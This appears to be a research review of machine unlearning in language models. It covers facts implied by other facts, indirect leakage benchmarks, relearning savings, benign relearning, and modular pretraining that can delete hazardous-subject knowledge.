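- Ben's mother is Anna.
- Clara's mother is Anna.
- Ben's sister is Clara.

A developer wants to remove the first fact. The second fact implies it directly. The third and fourth together also imply it if we ignore half-sisters, because Ben and his sister then have the same mother. The developer therefore also has to remove the second fact and either the third or the fourth.

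| Removed along with the target | What the model still knows |
|---|---|
| Ben's mother is Anna; Clara's mother is Anna | Ben's sister is Clara |
| Ben's mother is Anna; Ben's sister is Clara | Clara's mother is Anna |

Both sets of deletions are minimal, because restoring any one of the removed facts would make the target deducible again. But one set deletes a fact about Clara's mother and the other deletes a fact about Ben's sister, and the definition gives no basis for preferring either set.

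Every successful removal here also makes the model lose at least two true facts that nobody asked to remove. If a fact follows from others, an unlearning method can't deeply unlearn it while leaving all the others intact. Some of what editing and unlearning papers count as collateral damage may therefore be necessary.

### How more routes raise the cost

A route is a group of facts that together imply the target. For example, the facts that the Louvre is in Paris and that it is in the French capital together imply that Paris is the capital of France. The Eiffel Tower provides another route, as does every other landmark that the model places both in Paris and in the French capital. A highly connected entity probably has more routes, but a link helps only if it contributes to implying the target, so the link between the Louvre and the designer of its glass pyramid doesn't help.

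Suppose a target fact can be recovered by $d$ routes, each with two premises, and no two routes share a premise. To prevent recovery, a developer must delete at least one premise from each route, which takes at least $d$ deletions besides the target. Deleting either premise breaks a route, so there are $2^d$ minimal sets of premises to delete.

Deletions can also fail. Suppose the target fact is gone and each further deletion succeeds independently with probability 0.9. The probability that all $d$ further deletions succeed, so that the target can no longer be recovered from other facts, is then $0.9^d$.

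| Separate routes | Further deletions needed | Minimal choices | Probability that all routes close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 5 | 32 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,024 | 0.35 |

These probabilities are hypothetical, and the assumption that deletions succeed or fail independently is doubtful. Developers usually attempt all the deletions in one round of training, so an update that is too weak for one fact is probably too weak for similar ones. If all the deletions succeeded or failed together, the probability of closing every route would stay at 0.90 however many routes there were. It would be 0.50 for five routes and zero for ten if no two deletions failed together. Deleting both premises of every route would close all ten with probability 0.90 if the deletions were independent, but would take 20 deletions instead of ten.

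Real routes may also share premises. If Ben had several sisters, many longer routes might depend on the single fact "Ben's mother is Anna." The smallest number of deletions that breaks every route is therefore a better measure of the difficulty of removing a fact than the number of routes is.

### The first tests, in 2024

Wu and colleagues tested deep unlearning on 100 invented people, with 400 facts about family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules for deducing one relationship from others. For more than half of the family facts, their search found between 6 and 17 minimal sets of deletions. Unlearning a single fact sometimes required more than ten deletions.

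They fine-tuned four models on these facts, the largest with 8 billion weights, and tried to remove 55 family facts one at a time with four methods, including gradient ascent and NPO. They scored each attempt on recall and accuracy. Recall is the share of facts the method removed from the minimal set it came closest to removing completely. Accuracy is the share of all other facts that the model kept.

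Gradient ascent removed the target fact with little other loss. But no combination of method and model averaged 0.8 on both recall and the share of other facts kept. The best result came from gradient ascent on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, which kept an average of 77% of the other facts once recall had reached 0.8. Most of the lost facts were about family, while the model kept more of the biographical facts, such as jobs and birthplaces.

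Even a recall of 0.8 is a lenient standard, because if a method has removed only 80% of the closest minimal set, the target still follows from what remains. On the other hand, the test measures whether a person with the rules could deduce the target, not whether the model would do so when asked. The models are also small and old by present standards, and they learned the invented facts through fine-tuning, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

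### Asking about a fact indirectly

Two 2026 benchmarks that test real facts learned in pretraining mostly ask questions that depend on the removed fact, instead of checking whether other facts imply it. For example, after a model has unlearned the capital of France, a tester might ask which river runs through the French capital. The model may answer "the Seine" because it still uses "Paris" as an intermediate step, or because it learned directly that the Seine runs through the French capital. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that the model still has the removed fact.

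In *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) turned each fact they took from Wikidata into a direct question, paraphrases, a reverse question and questions that need two or three steps. They trained the models to unlearn only the direct question. They measured damage using other facts about the same subject, choosing ones that did not connect to the removed answer within three links. For example, a model that unlearns Einstein's Nobel Prize should still know his birthplace.

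The table gives results for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. A forgetting score of 1 means the answer contains none of the correct wording. The last column measures how much of the correct wording appears in answers about facts the model should keep.

| Method | Direct | Paraphrase | Reverse | Two or three steps | Facts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
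| NPO | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.94 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Instruction in the prompt to refuse | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| NEDS | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

NPO had much less effect on reverse questions than on direct ones. The gap was even wider on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, where gradient ascent scored 0.99 on direct questions but only 0.32 on reverse ones, slightly below the score before unlearning. Asking the reverse question therefore retrieved the fact as well as it had before. Meng and colleagues found a similar one-way effect when they edited facts with ROME.

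Dahal and colleagues propose NEDS, which combines NPO with ordinary training on ten related facts so that the model keeps them. NEDS looks nearly perfect in the table, but other results in the paper suggest that much of the apparent forgetting is suppression. The model's average probability for the words of the correct answer fell only from 0.94 to 0.79 on direct questions and from 0.88 to 0.75 on multi-step questions. In a separate robustness test on the same model, NEDS scored 0.06 on direct questions, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.00 in the table.

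Accuracy on related knowledge also fell sharply on another benchmark, RWKU, which covers famous people. NEDS reduced accuracy on the material to forget from 79.6% to 50.9%, but it also reduced accuracy on neighbouring facts from 90.7% to 57.7%. NPO kept accuracy on neighbouring facts at 86.7%, but it removed less of the material to forget.

GONE includes only well-known entities, so it can't show whether dense association makes indirect leakage worse. Its scoring is also sensitive to wording. With NPO, the score on facts the model was supposed to keep rose from 0.73 to 0.94, presumably because NPO changed how the model phrased its answers.

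Qian, Zhang and colleagues compared more ways of asking in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (August 2026). They wrote questions with six logical structures, based on Wikidata facts and the Harry Potter books, and tested six unlearning methods on three models with 8 to 32 billion weights. The table shows how far accuracy fell relative to its level before unlearning, averaged over the 18 combinations of method and model. A negative figure means accuracy rose.

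| Type of question | Average fall in accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 44% | 6% to 80% |
| Chain of facts | 43% | −16% to 83% |
| General rule applied to a case | 36% | −55% to 77% |
| Reasoning back from a consequence that didn't occur | 34% | −44% to 89% |
| Eliminating alternatives | 39% | 5% to 81% |
| Another name for the subject | 47% | 18% to 82% |
| What two things have in common | 53% | 11% to 88% |

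Nearly every combination left at least one kind of indirect question less affected than the direct one. With gradient ascent, NPO and task vectors (a method that subtracts the weight changes produced by extra training on the forget set), accuracy fell by 52% on direct questions but only 23% on elimination questions. But chains of facts, which most earlier tests used, were about as hard for the unlearned models as direct questions, and questions about what two things have in common were harder.

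Part of that difference may come from the questions. An elimination question rules out some wrong answers, which helps a model that has only partly lost the fact. Some questions that require reasoning backwards hardly need the fact. One published example asks what follows if every student of Dumbledore learns advanced magic and somebody won't learn it, which a model could answer correctly without having heard of Dumbledore.

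Damage to general reasoning can make a fact seem removed, because the model will fail questions with several steps even if it still has the fact. On the Llama model, a method called PALU halved performance on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Another method, RMU, preserved 99% of the original performance but removed little of the target knowledge. Qian and colleagues found no method that removed facts well along every route and kept the model's reasoning intact.

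### Finding the routes and cutting them

If a model can still infer a removed fact from other facts, a developer could try to find all the ways it can do so and block them by removing a few of those other facts. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, September 2026) presents a method for this called DUMIC and tests it on relationships in the Harry Potter books. For example, the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings follows from their having the same parents.

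DUMIC first searches for chains of facts that connect the subject of the target to its answer. It asks the model about related entities, and also looks for entities that show up in the model's internal states but not in its replies. A second language model then checks whether each chain really implies the target. Finally, the method chooses the set of supporting facts that breaks every chain at the lowest total cost:

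$$C^*=\arg\min_{C}\sum_{t\in C}u(t)$$

Here $C$ is any set of facts that breaks all the chains found, and $u(t)$ is the model's confidence in fact $t$. Confidence is a rough measure of what the model would lose. The method therefore tends to delete facts that the model has less confidence in, which are probably also easier to remove.

The researchers chose the 100 known facts with the most supporting chains. On Qwen3.5-27B, the search found 2,618 valid chains for 96 of these targets, or about 27 each. If the chains had been entirely separate, breaking them would have taken at least 2,618 deletions. DUMIC needed to delete only 136 facts besides the 100 targets. The chains evidently overlap a great deal, at least in a fictional world full of large families, so the route-counting illustration greatly exaggerates the number of deletions needed there.

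The researchers then compared unlearning the targets alone, with DUMIC's selection, and with every fact on the chains. The table gives results for NPO with a retain loss. The route score is 1 if the model gets at least one fact wrong on every known chain, with partial credit for lower confidence. Nearby facts are those within three links of the target that don't help to imply it.

| Model | Facts unlearned | Route score | Same answers on nearby facts | Score on reasoning tasks |
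|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100 (targets only) | 0.56 | 95% | 88% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 236 (DUMIC) | 0.88 | 89% | 89% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 616 (all supporting facts) | 0.95 | 61% | 88% |
| Gemma4-31B | 100 (targets only) | 0.39 | 93% | 78% |
| Gemma4-31B | 232 (DUMIC) | 0.58 | 84% | 74% |
| Gemma4-31B | 639 (all supporting facts) | 1.00 | 20% | 66% |

Unlearning only a few chosen supporting facts avoided much of the damage from unlearning them all. With gradient ascent on Gemma, unlearning every supporting fact left the model unable to do any of the reasoning tasks. With DUMIC, which chooses a few, the model scored 70%, compared with 74% when only the target facts were unlearned.

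Some of DUMIC's advantage comes from training on more examples. Wang and colleagues checked this on Qwen by expanding the set of target examples to 236 without adding supporting facts. With the method in the table, this raised the route score from 0.56 to 0.72, compared with 0.88 for DUMIC, so about half of DUMIC's gain came from the choice of facts. With plain gradient ascent, the choice of facts accounted for less than half of the gain, and DUMIC kept 75% of the answers on nearby facts, compared with 86% for the larger set of target examples.

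The route score also averages over chains and targets, so a high score doesn't mean that a typical target is safe. A target with 27 chains could score above 0.9 with two of them still open, and one open chain may be enough to recover the target. The share of targets with every chain closed, which corresponds to the last column of the route-counting table, would be a more useful measure. The score also measures what the model knows about each step, not whether it can still produce the target.

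These results also don't show that facts with more routes are harder to remove. When the researchers varied the number of targets, the average route score was 0.99 for the 50 facts with the most chains, 0.92 for the top 100 and 0.73 for the top 200. The best-connected facts therefore had the best scores, the opposite of what we would expect if more routes made a fact harder to remove. But the larger groups also required more deletions at once, and the search may have missed more chains for the added facts. A fair test would remove the same number of facts each time and compare facts with many routes to facts with few.

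### Popular and little-known people

Maharjan and Liu compared people at the two extremes of popularity in November 2026 and examined how the model reached its answers. A ShadowBench question gives one fact about an unnamed person and asks which of four other facts is about the same person. For example, the founder of the space company Blue Origin also founded Amazon. The wrong options describe people of the same gender, field and approximate period, so that a model can't easily rule them out.

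The researchers used NPO to train Qwen3-8B, a model that writes out its reasoning, to unlearn popular and niche people. Popular people were in the top tenth of their field on a score that combined page views, references and the length of their Wikipedia article. Niche people were in the bottom tenth of those whose articles had at least 15 sentences. The training material named each person explicitly. The table shows how often the model named the person in its reasoning after this training, and how often it chose the right option.

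| Field | Popular: named | Popular: correct | Niche: named | Niche: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 92.2% | 64.9% | 0% | 90.0% |
| Sports | 74.0% | 79.0% | 0% | 60.0% |
| Entertainment | 76.7% | 36.6% | 0% | 62.5% |

Guessing would give 25%, so the model still linked the facts well above chance in most cases, but only slightly above chance for popular entertainers. In technology and entertainment, it did better on niche people than on popular ones. Popularity therefore seems to have changed how the facts leaked as well as how much. For popular people, the model went from a description to the supposedly forgotten name, and often from the name to another fact, while for niche people it connected two facts without producing the name.

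Producing the person's name seems to help the model answer. On 50 questions that Qwen had answered correctly, accuracy fell to 63% when Qwen was told not to name the person while reasoning. But the standard prompt includes an instruction to work out whom each description refers to, so the high naming rates don't show that the model brought up the names spontaneously. The paper doesn't give a separate naming rate for niche people before unlearning, so it's unclear how far unlearning accounts for the 0%.

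The accuracy figures for niche people probably rest on very few questions, because the benchmark has about 8 to 11 questions per niche person, compared with 35 to 58 per popular person. If the researchers unlearned one niche person in each field, a single question could change the accuracy by ten points or more. The popular figure for technology comes from one person, Elon Musk.

Unlearning also damaged the model considerably. In the Musk experiment, perplexity on general text rose from 5.0 to 34.2. The test used only questions that the original model answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. It fell to 64.9% for Musk, but also to 75.8% for related people whom the model was supposed to remember, so most of the apparent forgetting could be general damage. After unlearning, a Llama 3 model gave Musk's name much less often, in 36% of cases with NPO and none with gradient ascent, but its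 accuracy on related people also fell, to 36.5% and 48.4%.

How well known a person is still matters when checking whether unlearning has worked. Searching a model's reasoning for the forgotten name could catch most of the leakage about someone like Musk, but Maharjan and Liu point out that it would miss leakage about a little-known person, whose name never appears there.

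## Whether removed facts return, and what broader or earlier intervention achieves

A model can fail every question about a fact and still have kept something of it. One way to find out is to teach it the fact again and see how quickly it learns. Ebbinghaus tested his own memory this way in 1879 and 1880. He learned series of 13 nonsense syllables until he could recite each one twice without a mistake, waited, and then relearned them to the same standard. If the first learning takes a time $L$ and relearning after a delay $t$ takes $L_t$, the savings are

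$$Q=\frac{L-L_t}{L}$$

Suppose someone needs 20 minutes to learn a list, and a month later can't recite any of it but relearns it in 16 minutes. The savings are 20%, so some of the first learning lasted even though a recall test would not have detected it. Ebbinghaus's savings were about 58% after 19 minutes, 34% after a day and around 20% after a month.

Developers rarely know how much training the original fact took, so the natural comparison is with a similar fact that the model never learned. If the new fact takes 10 updates to learn and the supposedly removed one takes 4 to relearn, the savings are 60%, which suggests the fact was suppressed. If both take 10, that is good evidence that it was removed.

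Savings, the fraction of the original learning time saved when relearning, are an imperfect way to compare famous facts with obscure ones. Murre and Chessa (2023), in *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure*, prove that savings don't depend on a memory's initial strength if strength grows in proportion to learning time. If a fraction $f$ of the strength survives, relearning takes $(1-f)L$, where $L$ is the original learning time, so the savings equal $f$. But the proof also assumes that strong and weak memories lose the same fraction, and whether frequent and rare facts do is what we want to find out. Models also don't learn at a steady rate, since the effect of an update depends on how confident the model already is. If savings were 60% for a famous fact and 30% for an obscure one, both would have left something behind, but the famous fact would not necessarily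 have left twice as much.

### Relearning a single fact

Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, measured savings for individual facts in October 2026, using a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. The facts were invented, such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium". Each fact had one of three histories:

- In the learned history, the model read the fact itself.
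- In the control history, it read about Myrorak's registry code and about somebody else whose element was zoridium, but never the fact.
- In the wrong-answer history, it read that Myrorak's element was queltrium.

Zhou rotated the histories so that every fact appeared in each one. The model then trained for 100 steps on about 3,000 other facts, which made it forget much of what it had learned. After that, Zhou taught it the correct facts and tested it on new wordings.

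Over the first 16 updates, the log-odds of the right answer rose by 0.177 more for learned facts than for control facts, and the advantage appeared in all three training runs. A fact that the model had never seen took a little under four updates to reach a probability of 0.9. Having learned the fact before saved about 0.69 of an update compared with the control history, or roughly 18% of the cost of learning it from scratch. (This figure is approximate, because Zhou tested the model after two and four updates and estimated what happened in between.)

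The control history shows that familiarity with the name, the answer or the style of the sentences cannot explain the result. The wrong-answer history, which tests whether practice at answering questions about Myrorak's element is enough, gave no advantage over the control. This is weaker evidence, because the competing wrong answer might have cancelled a benefit from practice.

The model had not completely forgotten the learned facts: when relearning began, it still favoured the right answer by about 0.4 log-odds more than in the control history. The savings remained after Zhou adjusted for this difference in two ways, but an adjustment is less convincing than a true match. Zhou also tried to force deeper forgetting, but the only method that brought the two histories close to matching wrecked the model. The result therefore shows that a partly forgotten fact can be easier to relearn, in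 one small model and after ordinary further training. It doesn't show how much of a fact remains after an unlearning method is applied.

### Why harmless training can bring material back

Removed facts can also return when an unlearned model is fine-tuned on harmless text that doesn't contain them, as several groups have found. The usual explanation was that the text was on a related topic. BLUR, a 2025 benchmark, compared texts that were more or less closely related to the removed material. For Harry Potter trivia, these were descriptions of Harry Potter, general text about wizards, and meaningless Latin filler. BLUR's results suggested that more closely related texts restored more of the removed material.

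*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, February 2026) disputed this. BLUR had trained models for one pass through each text, so they got more updates from longer texts. When Yoon and colleagues gave every text the same number of updates and took the best score during training, most of the advantage of closer topics disappeared. Even the Latin filler brought back about as much Harry Potter trivia as the descriptions did. But taking the best of several fluctuating scores can itself narrow a gap, so topic may matter somewhat more than this comparison suggests.

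They then compared topic with sentence form on TOFU. After a Llama 2 model had unlearned ten invented authors, they tested whether further training would make it name an author again when given a birthplace and date of birth. They trained some copies of the model on other questions about the same authors, and other copies on questions in the tested form about different authors.

With all three unlearning methods, questions in the same form brought back more names than questions about the same authors did. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, questions about the same authors brought back no names, even though the questions contained the authors' names. Questions in the same form restored the missing names after a few updates.

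The likely reason is that the answers share a stock opening, "The full name of the author is", and unlearning had made this opening much less probable while affecting the names less. Training on other authors restored the opening, and the model could then continue with the old name. But the questions differed in direction as well as form. Most questions about the same authors gave the name and asked for another detail, while the test gave details and asked for the name, and models often store the two directions separately. TOFU's questions are also unusually uniform, so the finding may not carry over to real facts. If it does, training on other countries' capitals might bring back "Paris" more readily than training on a text about French history.

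If unlearning mostly blocks a shared way of answering, it should be hard to predict which particular facts will return. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found this on TOFU. The study checked 398 unlearned models for cases where a forgotten author's name was missing from the output but still ranked among the ten likeliest words inside the model. In 85% of the models, this happened more often than in a model that had never learned the authors. The researchers then retrained a selection of the models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on the others. Models where the names had ranked in the top ten more often needed fewer updates to recover (rank correlation −0.70). But no measure they tried predicted well which individual facts would return, and the best scored 0.58, where 0.5 is chance.

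Shared entities matter more in knowledge-graph embeddings, which *When Forgotten Facts Return* (Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi, October 2026) examines. Unlike language models, these systems store one vector for each entity and use the vectors to score possible facts, without processing sentences. To delete a fact, an unlearning method moves the vectors of its two entities, which also disturbs other facts about them. Later training on true facts repairs that damage by moving the vectors back, which also restores the deleted fact.

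A model that never had the deleted facts can infer some of them from the rest of the graph, so Fazel and colleagues counted only the recovery beyond what such a model showed. In one test, the recovery was about as large as the loss the unlearning method had caused. Deleted facts about well-connected entities might return most readily, since more of the later training would update their vectors. In a language model, however, facts about an entity share weights with much else, so this test result is at most a hint about what happens there.

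### Whether frequent facts return more easily

No published study seems to test whether facts that were more frequent in pretraining return faster after unlearning. The closest work concerns fine-tuning on codes for biomedical terms. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) examined 43 codes that a model knew before fine-tuning, 24 of which it began to get wrong during fine-tuning. A term's popularity in the training text did not predict whether the model would get its code wrong, though a sample this small could reveal only a strong effect. *From Memorization to Generalization* (2025) found that models learned frequent identifiers more successfully, but it studied new learning rather than the return of removed facts.

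Even if someone found that facts about frequent entities return faster, the result would be ambiguous. Models tend to learn new facts about these entities more easily, so "Paris" might come back quickly even if no trace of it had survived unlearning. A good test would borrow Zhou's idea of a matched control. Researchers could unlearn the capital of France and the capital of an obscure country until both answers were equally improbable, then compare how quickly the model relearned each capital with how quickly it learned an invented fact about the same country. If relearning had a larger advantage for France, that would be evidence that unlearning leaves more behind when the entity is frequent.

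### More steps

The simplest way to go beyond a single targeted update is to keep training. The best evidence on what this achieves comes from *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026), although the study narrowed the training data and did not use an unlearning method. The researchers trained small models on sequences from an artificial grammar, then continued training them on sequences that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the deleted rules, but they could still interpret a deleted rule when it appeared in the prompt. This ability took orders of magnitude more training steps to fade.

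A model trained on English and French, and then on English alone, behaved similarly. Well before step 100, it stopped writing French. Until about step 100, retraining on French restored the language immediately, but afterwards the model's ability to relearn it dropped markedly. Larger models trained on computer code showed the same pattern only in some cases.

The output changes quickly because successive updates push in the same direction. The knowledge behind it erodes through random differences between updates, which partly cancel out. If each update has size $\eta$, then $n$ updates move the weights a distance of about $\eta n$ when they all point the same way and about $\eta\sqrt{n}$ when they are random. Covering a given distance therefore takes a number of steps proportional to $1/\eta$ in the consistent case and $1/\eta^2$ in the random one. With a learning rate ten times lower, suppressing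 the output takes about ten times as many steps and eroding the knowledge takes about a hundred times as many. Experiments at three learning rates matched this prediction.

More training steps can therefore slow relearning and eventually remove the knowledge behind the answer, but this late removal isn't targeted. It went just as fast when the researchers stopped the loss from pushing down rules that were already suppressed. Presumably it would also erode other knowledge that the continued training didn't use. Pulling the weights back towards their original values could limit this damage, but in these experiments a strong enough pull also preserved the deleted rules.

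### More wordings

Longer training on one wording is not equivalent to training on several. Suppose gradient ascent makes "Paris" less probable after prompt A, and we want to know what happens after prompt B. Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the gradients of the answer's log-probability after the two prompts. For small steps, each fall in log-probability after A comes with a fall after B that is smaller or larger by the factor

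$$r=\frac{g_A\cdot g_B}{|g_A|^2}$$

If $r$ is 0.2, lowering the log-probability by 5 after prompt A lowers it by only 1 after prompt B. A fall of 5 after B would require a fall of 25 after A. By then NPO would have almost stopped pushing, and plain gradient ascent would probably have damaged much else. If $r$ is zero, extra steps on A don't help at all, whereas training on B directly does. (This is a simplified calculation, since the gradients change during training.)

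Yoon and colleagues' results fit this account. The longer they ran unlearning on TOFU's original questions, the more it suppressed stock phrases rather than names. When they used GPT-4o to reword the questions in varied ways, the model lost the phrases and names about equally and took fewer steps to stop giving the names. After 50 unlearning steps, training on other authors no longer brought the names back. Average performance on the authors the model was meant to remember was 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.16 after unlearning with the original questions.

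That is the best evidence for using more wordings, and the extra work is modest, mainly writing and checking the paraphrases. But 0.31 is still low, and the test of whether facts return may have been too easy. Rewording lowered the forget set's similarity to the questions used in the later fine-tuning from 0.45 to 0.22. A stricter test would also fine-tune on questions that match the new wordings.

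A developer can also get wider coverage by choosing which weights to change. *Mechanistic Unlearning* found that changing the components that look up facts made unlearning and editing hold up better across question formats and resist relearning. The developer has to locate those components first.

### More supporting facts and repeated rounds

Removing supporting facts addresses the model's ability to infer a target fact, which rewording doesn't. Wang and colleagues' Harry Potter experiments showed that removing a few well-chosen supporting facts blocks many of the ways to infer the target, but it also removes other true facts and does some damage to nearby knowledge. The experiments measured what the model knew just after unlearning, so they don't show whether the target would return after later training. The work on knowledge-graph embeddings suggests a possible drawback, since removing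 more facts about an entity could leave more damage for later training to repair.

There seems to be little direct evidence on repeated unlearning, in which a developer unlearns a fact, trains the model further, checks what has returned and unlearns it again. Some methods approximate this process by simulating later training during unlearning. Fazel and colleagues' method predicts how future updates will move the vectors and chooses changes that those updates are less likely to reverse. Compared with the strongest existing method for knowledge graphs, it reduced the excess return by 46% to 63% on one graph and 50% to 82% on another. Defences they adapted from other neural networks did not reduce the return to the level of a retrained model.

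Repeated rounds also cost more each time, and they are risky if the developer trains against the same test used to detect remaining knowledge. Song and colleagues added their internal-access measure to the unlearning loss. With the strongest penalty, the score fell (improved) from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of facts that came back after retraining rose from 28% to 39%. The model did better on the test without losing the knowledge. A developer who runs several rounds should therefore keep at least one test out of the training.

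### Intervention during pretraining

A developer can filter the relevant text out of the training data instead of removing the knowledge afterwards, but that text is hard to identify accurately. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier that catches 98% of hazardous biology text, but only 44% of what it flags is hazardous. Using it would discard more than 8% of the training data.

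Shilov and colleagues' own method trains the model on all the data but confines the unwanted knowledge to weights they can delete. Text labelled as biology could change only a small reserved part of each layer, as in Wybitul and colleagues' later experiment. After training, Shilov and colleagues set those weights to zero.

The researchers tested this on a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, then measured how much retraining it needed to match an ordinary model on biology again.

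| How biology was removed | Updates to recover | Biology text needed (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out medicine, chemistry and environmental articles as well | 350 | 92 million |
| Deleting the reserved weights | 350 | 92 million |

If we treat the most strictly filtered model as one that never learned biology, the RMU model saved 300 of 350 updates (86%) in relearning it, and the model with deleted weights saved none. The comparison is imperfect because the filtered model had still picked up some biology from other articles. The model with deleted weights was also slightly worse in general, which may have slowed its relearning a little.

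The method's main advantage over filtering is in handling unlabelled text. In a smaller model meant to lose Spanish, 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens added only about as much Spanish to the remaining weights as one million would have in ordinary training. What the model learns from text on a subject seems to go into the reserved weights once labelled examples have established the pattern. The method needed 5% to 6% more computing to reach the same general performance.

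In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (July 2026) extended the idea to models with up to 5 billion weights, adding a removable module for each of four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity. With a module deleted, the model performed much like one trained without that subject's text and was about as hard to retrain on that subject. A single training run could replace five separately filtered models. When half of the data had no labels, the modules isolated the knowledge better than filtering did. After a module was deleted, larger models fell further behind an ordinary model of the same size on the removed subject, though they still knew more about it than smaller ones. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not applied the method to its production models.

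Moving knowledge into removable parts after pretraining is harder, because the ordinary weights already contain it. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (October 2026) tried this with models made of many specialised subnetworks called experts. When new biology was blocked from reaching the original experts, accuracy on hazardous-biology questions was still 68.4% after the added experts were removed. Further measures moved out more of the knowledge, but a separate clean-up step still had to remove 30.5 to 36.6 percentage points of accuracy.

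These experiments all removed a language or a whole subject, which people can label at least roughly. A single fact, such as the capital of France, would be much harder to separate this way. Text that is mainly about politics, sport, art or travel often states or implies it, so filtering out every trace would remove a great deal of useful material. The developer would also have to choose the fact before training, which rules this approach out for most requests to delete or correct something in a finished model.
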